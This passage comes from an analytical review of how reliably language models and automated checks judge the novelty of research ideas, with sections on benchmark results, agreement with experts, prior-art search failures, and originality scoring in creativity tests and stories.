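Wu and colleagues also scored how closely the comments matched the authors' description. Human reviewers scored 2.79 out of 5, and GPT-4o scored up to 3.70. A model can score high by restating the introduction, which does little for an editor who wants an independent opinion.

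The balance of praise and criticism depended on the model. GPT-4o was about as positive as the reviewers but made fewer negative comments and more neutral ones. SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, was much more negative than the reviewers, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it sometimes invented faults. General-purpose models may be lenient because of their training, and training on reviews can make a model too harsh instead.

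### Models and experts on the same research questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) looked at research questions instead of full ideas, because a judge can compare questions without assessing a method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent, well-cited computer science papers. For each one, a model read the earlier papers that had influenced the authors, identified gaps in them and proposed five questions. The authors' question served as a reference.

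Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. The models scored one question at a time in standalone scoring, and the reference and all five generated questions together in side-by-side scoring. The benchmark counts a win for the generating model if the judge gives any of its five questions a higher score than the reference.

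GPT-5.5's questions did best. With Gemini as the judge, they won on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases when questions were scored separately and 79.3% when they were scored side by side. With DeepSeek as the judge, they won in 43.3% and 53.3% of cases, respectively. Sinhahajari and colleagues call the high scores a "novelty mirage" that side-by-side scoring amplifies.

These win rates are weak evidence of bias on their own, because the generating model has five chances and the reference has one. If all six questions were equally good and no scores tied, one of the five would come first 83% of the time. Leaving out ties, GPT-5.5 won 86% of Gemini's standalone comparisons and 91% of its side-by-side ones. DeepSeek's figures were 85% and 88%. Ties can also raise the expected win rate for equally good questions above 83%. Side-by-side scoring therefore seems mainly to have broken ties, in roughly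 the proportion one would expect from the undecided cases.

In 50 cases, two experts judged whether GPT-5.5's best question or the reference was less obvious, without knowing which one was GPT-5.5's.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

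Sinhahajari and colleagues then changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's instructions to encourage broader questions and repeated the exercise with its questions for another 50 cases. The experts still preferred the reference, in 62% and 56% of cases. Gemini preferred its own questions by 50% to 22%, while DeepSeek was almost evenly split, at 40% to 38%.

Sinhahajari and colleagues report percent agreement. Combining it with the preferences above gives Cohen's kappa.

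| Pair of judges | Agreement, GPT-5.5's questions | Kappa | Agreement, Gemini's questions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 60% | 0.21 | 54% | 0.17 |
| The two models | 52% | 0.09 | 62% | 0.42 |
| An expert and a model | 22–40% | 0.03–0.06 | 30–40% | 0.01–0.06 |

Experts and models agree little, mostly because their overall preferences are opposite. Kappa, which corrects for those preferences, shows almost no agreement between them about particular cases. But the experts also agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.21. With 50 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the study can't show that experts agree with one another more than with models.

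Expert 1 and Gemini had opposite preferences overall. Expert 1 preferred the reference in 39 cases and GPT-5.5's question in seven, while Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 41 and the reference in four. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Expert 2's preference, 28 cases to 19, could be due to chance.

The choice of questions may have contributed to the difference. If the judging models' scores determined which of GPT-5.5's five questions was best, as they do in the main benchmark, those models were comparing the reference with a question that they, not the experts, had picked. Keeping the candidate that a model scores highest is still risky, because the experts often thought less of the winner.

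Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the reference questions from the gaps and contributions in each paper, so they are not in the authors' own words. People checked 50 of the questions and found that the papers addressed all of them. However, Gemini was given each paper's contributions when it wrote the reference, while GPT-5.5 was given only the earlier work. The papers were also successful ones, because Sinhahajari and colleagues started with the 10% most cited in each subfield. An expert who recognised the work behind a question might have rated the question higher because of the work's later success.

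### Narrow questions

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had the two judging models rate this directly, their ratings supported the complaint. On a scale from 0 to 3, where higher means more tied to the source, GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.17 and the reference questions averaged 0.47.

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that the experts' judgments of non-obviousness align strongly with the models' judgments of narrowness. In the 50 cases with GPT-5.5's questions, the models' choice of the less narrow question matched Expert 1's choice of the less obvious one 72% to 76% of the time, and Expert 2's 46% to 50% of the time. But always choosing the reference question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%. The models' judgments of narrowness therefore did not help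 to predict when an expert would not choose the reference.

The change to Gemini's instructions is better evidence that its novelty scores respond to specificity. The new questions were less tied to their sources, dropping from 1.00 to 0.47 on the narrowness scale. Gemini's scores also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. Detailed questions may look newer because few papers match all their details. The broader questions may also have been worse, but the experts gave no sign of this, since they preferred the reference about as often or less often in the second set.

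### Preference for a model's own text

A judge with self-preference gives higher scores to text from its own model than other judges do. Both judges in RQ-Bench also generated questions, so their scores can be compared to check for self-preference, although RQ-Bench wasn't designed to measure it.

| Questions by | Non-obviousness, scored by Gemini | Scored by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.81 | 2.08 |
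| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Reference | 1.41 | 1.68 |

Each figure for a generating model is the average score of its best question out of five. Gemini scored its own questions 0.03 points higher than DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek also scored Gemini's questions 0.02 points higher than its own. Both judges gave GPT-5.5 the highest scores. These results show almost no sign of self-preference, but two judges are too few to rule it out in general.

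It is more plausible that the judges favor language models' output in general, since both preferred questions that models came up with to the reference questions, which came from published research. Prose style can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also wrote the reference questions and still gave them low scores. The judges may have been responding to the content, such as a precise statement of a gap in earlier papers. The instructions for generating questions asked for such a statement, and GPT-5.5's best questions scored 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap.

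### Sensitivity to the prompt

The same model can score ideas differently when its instructions change. In Liu and colleagues' test on 93 of Si and colleagues' proposals, novelty scores from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the correlation to 0.07, while showing it examples with scores raised the correlation to 0.30. Examples also raised the correlation for Qwen3 8B, from 0.22 to 0.28, but slightly lowered it for Qwen3 14B, from 0.34 to 0.32. With only 93 ideas, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

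Other studies also found no instruction that works best everywhere. On RINoBench, Schopf and colleagues compared seven prompting methods, and the best one varied from model to model. In NovBench, adding retrieved material to the prompt raised the match between GPT-5's mix of positive, neutral and negative comments and the reviewers' mix from 48% to 65%. The same change made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

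Wu and colleagues report that results stayed stable when they altered the input in controlled ways. This is consistent with the other findings, because changing a paper's text is different from changing the instructions. Neither kind of test shows whether a judge would score the same idea higher if it were written in more impressive language. To find out, a researcher could have someone write a plain and a promotional version of each idea, check that the content is identical, and compare the scores.

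### Why some results look better

The most favourable result comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave models the same rubric as the experts.

| Model | Correlation with experts' average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.09 |

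GPT-5.2's correlation is a little under two-thirds of the estimated ceiling of 0.67. It is above the 0.34 expected from one additional expert, although with 93 ideas its true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.58.

Recognising which ideas came from an AI, which alone would give a correlation of about 0.27, can't account for all of this. To reach 0.425, GPT-5.2's scores would also need a correlation of at least

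$$\sqrt{\frac{0.425^2-0.27^2}{1-0.27^2}}\approx0.34$$

with the experts' scores among ideas from the same source. Subject to the same sampling error, GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have some ability to rank ideas by novelty as these experts saw it.

The result is compatible with the poor scores on RINoBench, partly because a judge that avoids extreme scores gets a lower macro-F1 but can still have a high correlation. Another reason is that Si and colleagues' reviewers read the same proposals as the models, whereas ICLR's reviewers had full papers with results and rated novelty and significance together. A model given only a short description of an idea can't account for how well the experiments went.

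How well an automatic judge performs also depends on which ideas it is tested on. In Liu and Zhai's study, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with ICLR ratings, but the sample contained only the papers with the highest and lowest ratings. RINoBench also includes the many papers in between, which require finer distinctions.

The source of the ideas may explain the conflict with RQ-Bench. Si and colleagues' experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, so a judge biased toward AI ideas would agree with them more often. The experts in RQ-Bench preferred questions from published papers, so the same bias would count as an error there.

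The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tested in RQ-Bench. Later models may be better judges, but newer models have not reliably done better so far. On RINoBench, GPT-5.4 had a lower macro-F1 than the older GPT-5, 15.1 against 17.2, though its average error was smaller. In NovBench, the older GPT-4o covered more of the reviewers' points than GPT-5 under all three prompting methods.

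## Checking an idea against earlier work

A judge on RINoBench receives the related papers along with the idea. In real use, someone has to find those papers first, and the verdict depends on that search as much as on the judge.

### The steps of a check

In a full prior-art check, the evaluator splits the work into claims, searches for earlier work on them, ranks the results, compares each claim with the best matches, and gives a verdict that cites the evidence. Simpler checks leave most of this to one model. One example is in the AI Scientist, a program that automates research from the first idea to the finished paper. Its instructions let a language model query Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, several times and see the top ten abstracts for each query. The model should call the idea novel if it has searched enough without finding a paper that overlaps significantly. *The AI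 Scientist* (2024) and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) both reproduce these instructions.

Splitting an idea into claims can make a new idea look old. The first wheeled suitcase, for example, divides into a suitcase and a set of wheels, which both have precedents, so an evaluator has to treat the combination as a claim too. Splitting can also make an old idea look new if some of the claims are trivial, as happened with the opinion-pooling proposal.

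A search can miss earlier work that describes the same idea in different words. The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) is designed to prevent this for biological hypotheses. It identifies the intervention, its target, the measured outcome and the organism, then searches for many combinations of synonyms for the first two. It also searches by meaning instead of keywords to find papers with unusual terminology.

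Evaluators read only the top results, so they miss a precedent that ranks too low. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had cited a specific earlier paper to dispute a submission's novelty. When they ranked the earlier papers by similarity to the submission, the cited paper's median position was eighth. A check limited to the top five would have missed it in at least half the cases.

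*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check called ClaimNov that compares a new idea with earlier work claim by claim. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). If the ratings are too high, a shared topic counts as a precedent, and if they are too low, a renamed method passes as new.

The evaluator then has to combine the ratings into a verdict. ClaimNov converts them to values $e_i$ between 0 and 1, sorts them from highest to lowest, and calculates the coverage of a claim from its $k$ best matches as

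$$a=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i/2^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}1/2^{\,i-1}}.$$

If one of ten earlier papers contains the whole claim and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.5, even though one complete precedent is enough to show that the claim isn't new. In ClaimNov, a stronger model reads the matched claims and their sources before it passes or rejects the proposal, so the decision doesn't depend on coverage alone.

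### Why a failed search looks like novelty

Mistakes in splitting, comparing or combining claims can make an idea seem more or less novel than it is, but missing a precedent can only make it seem more novel. This is because the evaluator sees the same thing whether the search missed a precedent or none exists.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals that looked new, and told it to disguise the source. They then measured how often two models detected the copying under different conditions.

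| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Given the source paper | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| Searching Semantic Scholar | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Working from memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |

The models were about equally good at recognising a copy when given the source. In practice, a model must first find the source, so dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the search succeeded. The estimate is 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it wrote the disguises itself.

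At these rates, passing a check is weak evidence that an idea is new. Suppose half of 200 ideas have a precedent, and a check catches 68.5% of those without rejecting any new ideas. It will pass 100 new ideas and about 31 old ones, so 24% of the ideas it passes are old. If it catches only 51.3%, as Claude did, 33% of the ideas it passes are old.

Real searches are probably harder, because each disguised proposal copied a single paper, and Gupta and Pruthi chose the papers from results that the search engine had returned for the topic. The test also contained only copies, so a program that called everything a copy would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often the models would reject a new idea.

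Two specialised tools did worse. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught no plagiarism in a subset of 36 proposals.

### Testing checks by changing the literature

Liu and Zhai's benchmark tests whether a novelty score $s(P,C)$ responds correctly when the pool $C$ of earlier papers changes and the paper $P$ stays the same. It has three axioms, each with several tests.

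The redundancy axiom requires the score to fall when the pool covers more of the paper:

$$s(P,\,C\cup\{P\})<s(P,\,C).$$

The copy can be exact or a thorough paraphrase by a language model. In a harder version, a model extracts about seven claims from the paper's title and abstract and rewords them. Liu and Zhai then add a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the claims to the abstracts of earlier papers, one at the end of each, starting with the most similar paper. For comparison, they also add all the claims to one paper.

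The relevance axiom requires the score to rise when the pool has less to do with the paper:

$$s(P,\,C_{\text{far}})>s(P,\,C),$$

where $C_{\text{far}}$ contains papers from a distant field. Removing the works that the paper cites should also raise the score.

The time axiom requires the score to fall as the pool becomes more recent. Liu and Zhai divide the earlier papers by date into four groups of equal size, from the oldest, $W_1$, to the newest, $W_4$, and add a group $W_+$ published after the paper:

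$$s(P,W_i)>s(P,W_{i+1})\ \text{ for } i=1,2,3,\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(P,W_+)<s(P,W_4).$$

The tests covered up to 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. The next table shows, for each of eight systems, the percentage of papers whose scores moved in the right direction. Guessing would give 50%, but an unchanged score counts as a failure, so a system that rarely changes its score falls well below 50%.

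| System | Basis of comparison | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Quarter of claims, scattered | Distant field | Cited works removed | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Nearest paper | 100 | 99 | 66 | 100 | 59 | 42 |
| Neighbourhood density | Nearby papers | 99 | 97 | 53 | 99 | 79 | 36 |
| SemNovel | Position on a map of papers | 43 | 40 | 51 | 5 | 43 | 54 |
| FastTextLOF | Isolation of the title | 52 | 50 | – | 65 | 45 | 50 |
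| NovaScore | Single claims | 73 | 49 | 43 | 46 | 38 | 31 |
| AI Scientist's check | Model with search | 70 | 73 | 50 | 89 | 64 | 40 |
| RAG-Novelty | Model with a summary of similar papers | 28 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoResearchClaw's check | Shared words | 100 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The simplest methods are the best at detecting copies. Liu and Zhai tested the AI Scientist's check in just three of the areas, and it lowered its score for an exact copy only 70% of the time. Some failures have simple causes. For example, SemNovel redraws its map for every pool, and when Liu and Zhai kept the map fixed, its result for the distant field rose from 5% to almost 100%.

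The other two systems don't produce scores, so Liu and Zhai tested them only on redundancy. One was the tournament from Si and colleagues' study. When Liu and Zhai added a copy of a paper to the tournament, the paper's rank fell in 64% to 72% of cases, but it also fell in 66% to 77% of cases when they added an unrelated paper. This is unsurprising, since each comparison in the tournament is about which of two papers a conference accepted, not which is more novel.

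OpenNovelty extracts a paper's contributions and looks for earlier papers that refute each one. On 100 papers from two areas, it traced all the exact copies, 96% to 100% of the paraphrases and 76% to 78% of the scattered claims to the planted papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. It used about half a million tokens (word fragments) per paper.

No system reliably scored a paper lower against later work than against the newest earlier work. Liu and Zhai suspect that the systems respond to the period's vocabulary instead of its ideas. The test is also weaker than the others because it assumes the field has absorbed the paper's ideas. The later papers covered a median of only 232 days, and at least one of them cited the original in just 22% of cases. Even in those cases, the systems didn't clearly beat chance.

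### Ideas spread over several papers

The minimum-distance method converts each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Texts about similar things get similar numbers. The method reports the distance between a paper and its nearest neighbour. An exact copy has the same embedding as the original, so the distance is zero.

Scattering claims across abstracts hardly changes the score. An abstract with one added sentence is still mostly about its own subject, and the score depends only on the nearest paper. The average score fell from 0.230 with no claims planted to 0.211 with a quarter of them planted, but only to 0.206 with all of them. The first claims went into the most similar papers, where they could shorten the smallest distance. The later ones went into papers too far away to affect the score.

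The difference between comparing papers and comparing claims is the order of two operations. If $c(v,Q)$ is how fully an earlier paper $Q$ covers claim $v$, from 0 to 1, the coverage of an idea with $m$ claims is

$$\text{by paper: }\max_Q\frac1m\sum_v c(v,Q),\qquad\text{by claim: }\frac1m\sum_v\max_Q c(v,Q).$$

Coverage by paper and coverage by claim both equal 1 for an exact copy. If four earlier papers each contain a different one of an idea's four claims, coverage is 0.25 by paper, because no single paper contains more than one of the claims, and 1 by claim, because every claim appears in some paper.

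NovaScore compares claims, and its average score was almost the same whether the planted claims were in one paper (0.594) or several (0.593). But it failed to lower its score for 27% of exact copies, so choosing the right unit to compare doesn't help much if the comparisons are unreliable.

Counting by claim also has a drawback, because it treats the wheeled suitcase as old. Liu and Zhai accept that a new combination of known claims can be novel. Their test requires only that a paper score lower when earlier work contains its claims than when it doesn't. That requirement is reasonable even for the wheeled suitcase, but they don't specify how much lower the score should be.

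### Rejecting old ideas without losing new ones

A check that rejects everything will catch every old idea, so false alarms matter too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested ClaimNov and seven existing checks for both missed old ideas and false alarms. The old ideas were 95 recent conference papers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguised as proposals, at four levels of difficulty. The new ideas were 400 AI-generated proposals, each containing at least one contribution that researchers later published.

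The existing checks that rejected the most old work also tended to reject the most new ideas. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers (97%) but only 1.5% of the new ideas. Without the claim-by-claim evidence, its final judge rejected 11.8% of the new ideas.

The 97% is weak evidence of how well ClaimNov would do if it had to search for the source, because each disguised paper came with a pool of at most 20 papers that included the source, and ClaimNov compared each claim with up to ten of them. The figure is more comparable to Gupta and Pruthi's 89% for models that were given the source. If a real search found the source 77% of the time, ClaimNov would catch about 74% of the copies.

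Which ideas count as new also depends on a search, because Claude Opus 4.6 labelled a contribution as new if the eight most similar earlier papers did not contain it. This method would miss a precedent in a paper ranked ninth or lower, so some of the answers counted as false alarms may be correct rejections.

When only part of a proposal is old, a system that identifies that part and keeps the rest is more useful to a researcher than one that rejects the whole proposal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues added one known contribution to each of 100 new ideas. The novelty check ClaimNov still passed 91 of them, compared with 76 for the best existing check.

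### Agreement with reviewers

In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) built a program that checks the novelty of finished papers, and they compared its reports with what reviewers had written. The program collects the papers a submission cites and adds results from five keyword searches. It ranks them by embedding similarity, has a language model reorder them, and keeps the top 20. GPT-4.1 then summarises these papers, describes how they relate to one another, compares the submission's claims with them, and writes a paragraph on the submission's novelty.

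The test used 182 submissions to ICLR 2025 whose reviews discussed novelty at length. The table shows how often each evaluator's reasoning and conclusion matched a human reviewer's, and how often its conclusion was more favourable or less favourable than the reviewer's.

| Evaluator | Reasoning matched | Conclusion matched | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues' program | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
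| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

DeepReviewer and OpenReviewer are language models that other researchers trained to write complete reviews.

The program appears to agree with reviewers more than the reviewers agree with one another. To explain this, Afzal and colleagues looked at papers on which reviewers disagreed. Some reviewers had judged the method and others the application, and on one submission this led to opposite conclusions. On a paper about protein design, reviewers who knew the field's history recognised earlier work on recombination techniques, while others thought the techniques were new. Some reviewers also made only a general remark about an innovative approach, while others discussed specific techniques.

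The program covers all these aspects for every paper, so it has a good chance of mentioning whatever a particular reviewer cared about. The scoring checks whether the report makes the reviewer's points, which favours thorough reports. Part of the program's lead over human reviewers therefore probably comes from breadth rather than better judgement.

The evaluation also relied too heavily on GPT-4.1, which ran the program, rewrote the reviewers' scattered comments as reference texts, and judged whether the program's reports matched them. Afzal and colleagues had designed the program's instructions after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. Those instructions raised agreement on conclusions from 24.7% with a simple prompt to 71.5%, but nobody knows how much of that gain would carry over to new papers.

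The program's results were more modest when people judged its reports. Three doctoral students made 100 comparisons between the program's reports and those of other evaluators. The program won 36% of its comparisons with human reviewers and tied 41%.

The program also uses a finished paper's reference list, compiled by someone who knows the field, which a short AI-generated proposal may not have. In a separate test on 100 submissions, keyword searches without the reference lists found only 32% of the ten top-ranked papers that the full search found.

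### Two models with the same search tool

Newer models still disagree about novelty when they search the same literature. In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then searched arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and labelled each experiment, using "distinct" when they found no work that answered its question.

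| Label | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 387 | 298 |
| Close variant of existing work | 28 | 115 |
| Equivalent to existing work | 0 | 2 |

Cohen's kappa for which experiments were new was only 0.27, but it could not have exceeded about 0.31 because the two models flagged such different numbers of experiments. The totals and the kappa together imply that GPT-6.1 Sol also found close earlier work for about 25 of the 28 experiments that Claude flagged, compared with about eight expected by chance. The two models mostly agreed on the clearest cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged around 90 more.

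GPT-6.1 Sol may have found papers that Claude missed, or it may have counted looser matches as close variants. Reading the papers it cited in those 90 cases could show which. If those papers answer the experiments' questions, Claude labeled the experiments "distinct" because its searches missed the papers.

Kanke counts an experiment as new only if both models labelled it distinct, which leaves about 295 of the 415. Many of these are still obvious, but the original papers were only weeks old, so hardly anyone had time to publish a follow-up. When six models read each paper and listed the follow-ups they would propose, 44% of the 415 experiments matched a proposal, and most of those also counted as new.

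### Experts who look for copying

People also find more precedents when they expect them to exist. In the other part of their study, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 proposals from a slightly reduced version of Si and colleagues' program, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist.

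The experts scored 18 documents (36%) at 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 18 cases (24% of all documents). They could not reach the authors for the other six.

One confirmed case, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was among the examples Si and colleagues published. It follows an earlier paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty but renames the parts, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Neither Si and colleagues' reviewers nor the program's own prior-art check had detected the match. The reviewers had been asked to score novelty, and a reviewer with half an hour for a proposal may not search for a source without a reason to suspect one.

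The instruction to expect copying could also have led the experts to exaggerate the similarities. In four cases, the earlier authors lowered the similarity score by two points or more. Those authors were not neutral either, since a confirmed case gives their work credit. Most importantly, nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the 24% can't show that AI systems repeat earlier work more often than people do. It does show that an idea can get high novelty scores from experts even when closely similar work already exists.

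Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, found similar problems when they ran the program. They asked it for ways to save energy in recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. It produced ten ideas and wrongly marked several as novel. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method in which adjusting the model after each small batch of data is already well established.

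Beel and colleagues blame the program's simple keyword searches. The idea's title described micro-batching as a way to save energy, and a search for energy savings could easily miss older papers that discuss the technique in terms of speed or memory. Their test covered one topic and used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is better evidence about this kind of search than about current models.

### The dispute over the Erdős problems

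In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, said on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, objected that this misrepresented the results. His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, agreed that the solutions were already in the literature, but argued that finding them was valuable because the literature is hard to search.

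Both men had a valid point. GPT-5 had searched earlier work better than the catalogue's readers had in years. But "open" in the catalogue meant only that its editor knew of no solution, and it was a mistake to read it as meaning that nobody had solved the problem.

Even a perfect search of the literature can't find work that nobody has published. For example, a laboratory might study an enzyme for years without publishing anything, then give its notes to a language model, which helps explain how the enzyme works.

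A prior-art check would find no precedent, although the laboratory would already know much of the finding. To decide who discovered what, someone would have to compare the laboratory's dated records with what the model added.

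## Scoring originality in creativity tests and stories

A prior-art check compares an idea with everything published. Creativity tests compare a person's answer with other people's answers to the same question. This scoring doesn't rely on a search that could miss a precedent, but the score depends on who else took the test.

### One answer, four scores

The Alternative Uses Task, one of the most widely used creativity tests, asks people to list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object in a short time. In *The psychology of professional and student actors*, participants had two minutes for each of ten objects, including a brick, a fork and a shoe. Researchers score an answer's originality in four main ways. The table uses invented numbers to apply each method to two uses for a brick, "grind it up for pigment" and the more common "doorstop".

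| Method | Grind it up for pigment | Doorstop |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity in the sample | 99% | 80% |
| Semantic distance | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Model trained on human ratings (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Prompted language model (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The rarity score is 100% minus the share of the sample that had the idea, so an idea that one person in 100 thought of scores 99%. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* used this method, with two trained raters who sorted the answers into ideas and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.867). The score depends on which answers the raters treat as the same idea. If they grouped that one person's answer, "grind it up for pigment", with "draw on the pavement with it", which five other people had suggested, the score would drop to 94%. Nonsense also scores well, because few people come up with the same nonsense.

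Semantic distance needs no sample and no raters. A program converts the object and the answer into embeddings and calculates

$$d=1-\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings as vectors, and is smaller when the words appear in similar texts. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, give the example of a shovel and the answer "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle is 68 degrees and its cosine 0.37, so the distance is 0.63. In the invented case, the angle is 60 degrees for pigment and 66 for the doorstop, so the common answer beats the rare one. This could happen if bricks and pigments often appear together in texts about clay and colour. An irrelevant answer, such as "sonnet", might beat both.

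The third method trains a model on answers that people have already rated. The best-known example is Ocsai, whose developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 27,217 answers from nine datasets. If human raters gave about 3.4 to answers that suggested crushing a brick for its colour, Ocsai should give a similar score to a new answer with the same idea.

A prompted language model has only instructions, with no rated answers to learn from. Domanti and colleagues gave GPT-4o and their human raters the same instructions, to consider how uncommon, remote and clever each answer was. The model replied with a number from 10 to 50, which they converted to the raters' scale of 1 to 5. A prompted model may score "grind it to a fine red powder, mix it with linseed oil and paint the house it came from" higher than the five-word version, although the idea is nearly the same.

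### How well the scores match people's

How closely semantic distance matches human ratings depends on what researchers compare. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* reports that it explained about 80% of the variance in human ratings in one study, a correlation of about 0.9, while Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.20 from other work. The 80% comes from a statistical model that separates what several distance measures have in common from their individual errors. Correlations are also higher for people's average scores than for single answers. Semantic distance can therefore help to compare groups of people, but it is a poor way to pick out the best answer.

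It is also sensitive to wording. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, the researchers had to edit answers containing "DIY" because three AI systems had used it 14 times and 256 people only twice. A variant called maximum associative distance works better for answers of several words, according to *A mad method to assess idea novelty*.

Ocsai's scores have correlated at up to 0.81 with human ratings, which its makers at Open Creativity Scoring describe as approaching the ceiling set by agreement between raters. A correlation of 0.81 requires the human ratings to have a reliability of at least $0.81^2\approx0.66$. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) compared several scorers on people's answers in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*. According to Domanti and colleagues' summary, Ocsai matched human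 ratings best, followed by GPT-4 and then CLAUS, another trained scorer. All three matched human ratings better than semantic distance did.

A program can't necessarily replace a rater just because their scores correlate highly. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* accepts a correlation of 0.70 as enough for research on groups, but argues that researchers don't yet have the evidence about errors for each person that scoring individuals would require.

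### Panels of experts

Psychologists often judge the creativity of whole works, such as poems and collages, with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Everyone in a study does the same task, and people with experience in the field then rate the results independently. Each judge uses their own definition of creativity and rates the works relative to one another rather than against the best work in the field. A work counts as creative to the extent that the judges agree it is.

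These panels often report a reliability of 0.80 or more, far higher than the figures for referees. One reason is that they usually report the reliability of the panel's average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten judges with a single-rater reliability of 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, would reach 0.84. The formula also works in reverse:

$$r_1=\frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}.$$

If a panel of ten judges has a reliability of 0.80, a single judge's reliability is 0.29. The single-judge figure is about the same as that of the best of the four Norwegian grant funders, and close to the 0.258 for novelty scores of research ideas.

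The task also makes agreement easier. A judge can read thirty haiku on one theme in a sitting and remember most of them, and no judge benefits from knowing an obscure literature. Ordinary participants differ more in ability than researchers who submit papers, which raises reliability. Relative scoring helps because judges who see the whole set can use the full scale, so harsh and lenient judges give more similar marks.

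### Stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of 200 short stories with ordinary readers' ratings. People had posted 100 of the stories on a Reddit writing forum, and five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote 20 each. Llama 3.3 70B rated each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. It rated each quality separately because early tests suggested that rating them all at once made the scores more alike. A group of 115 academics, students and other readers provided 441 sets of ratings, about 2.2 per story.

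| Average score | Human stories, readers | AI stories, readers | Human stories, Llama | AI stories, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
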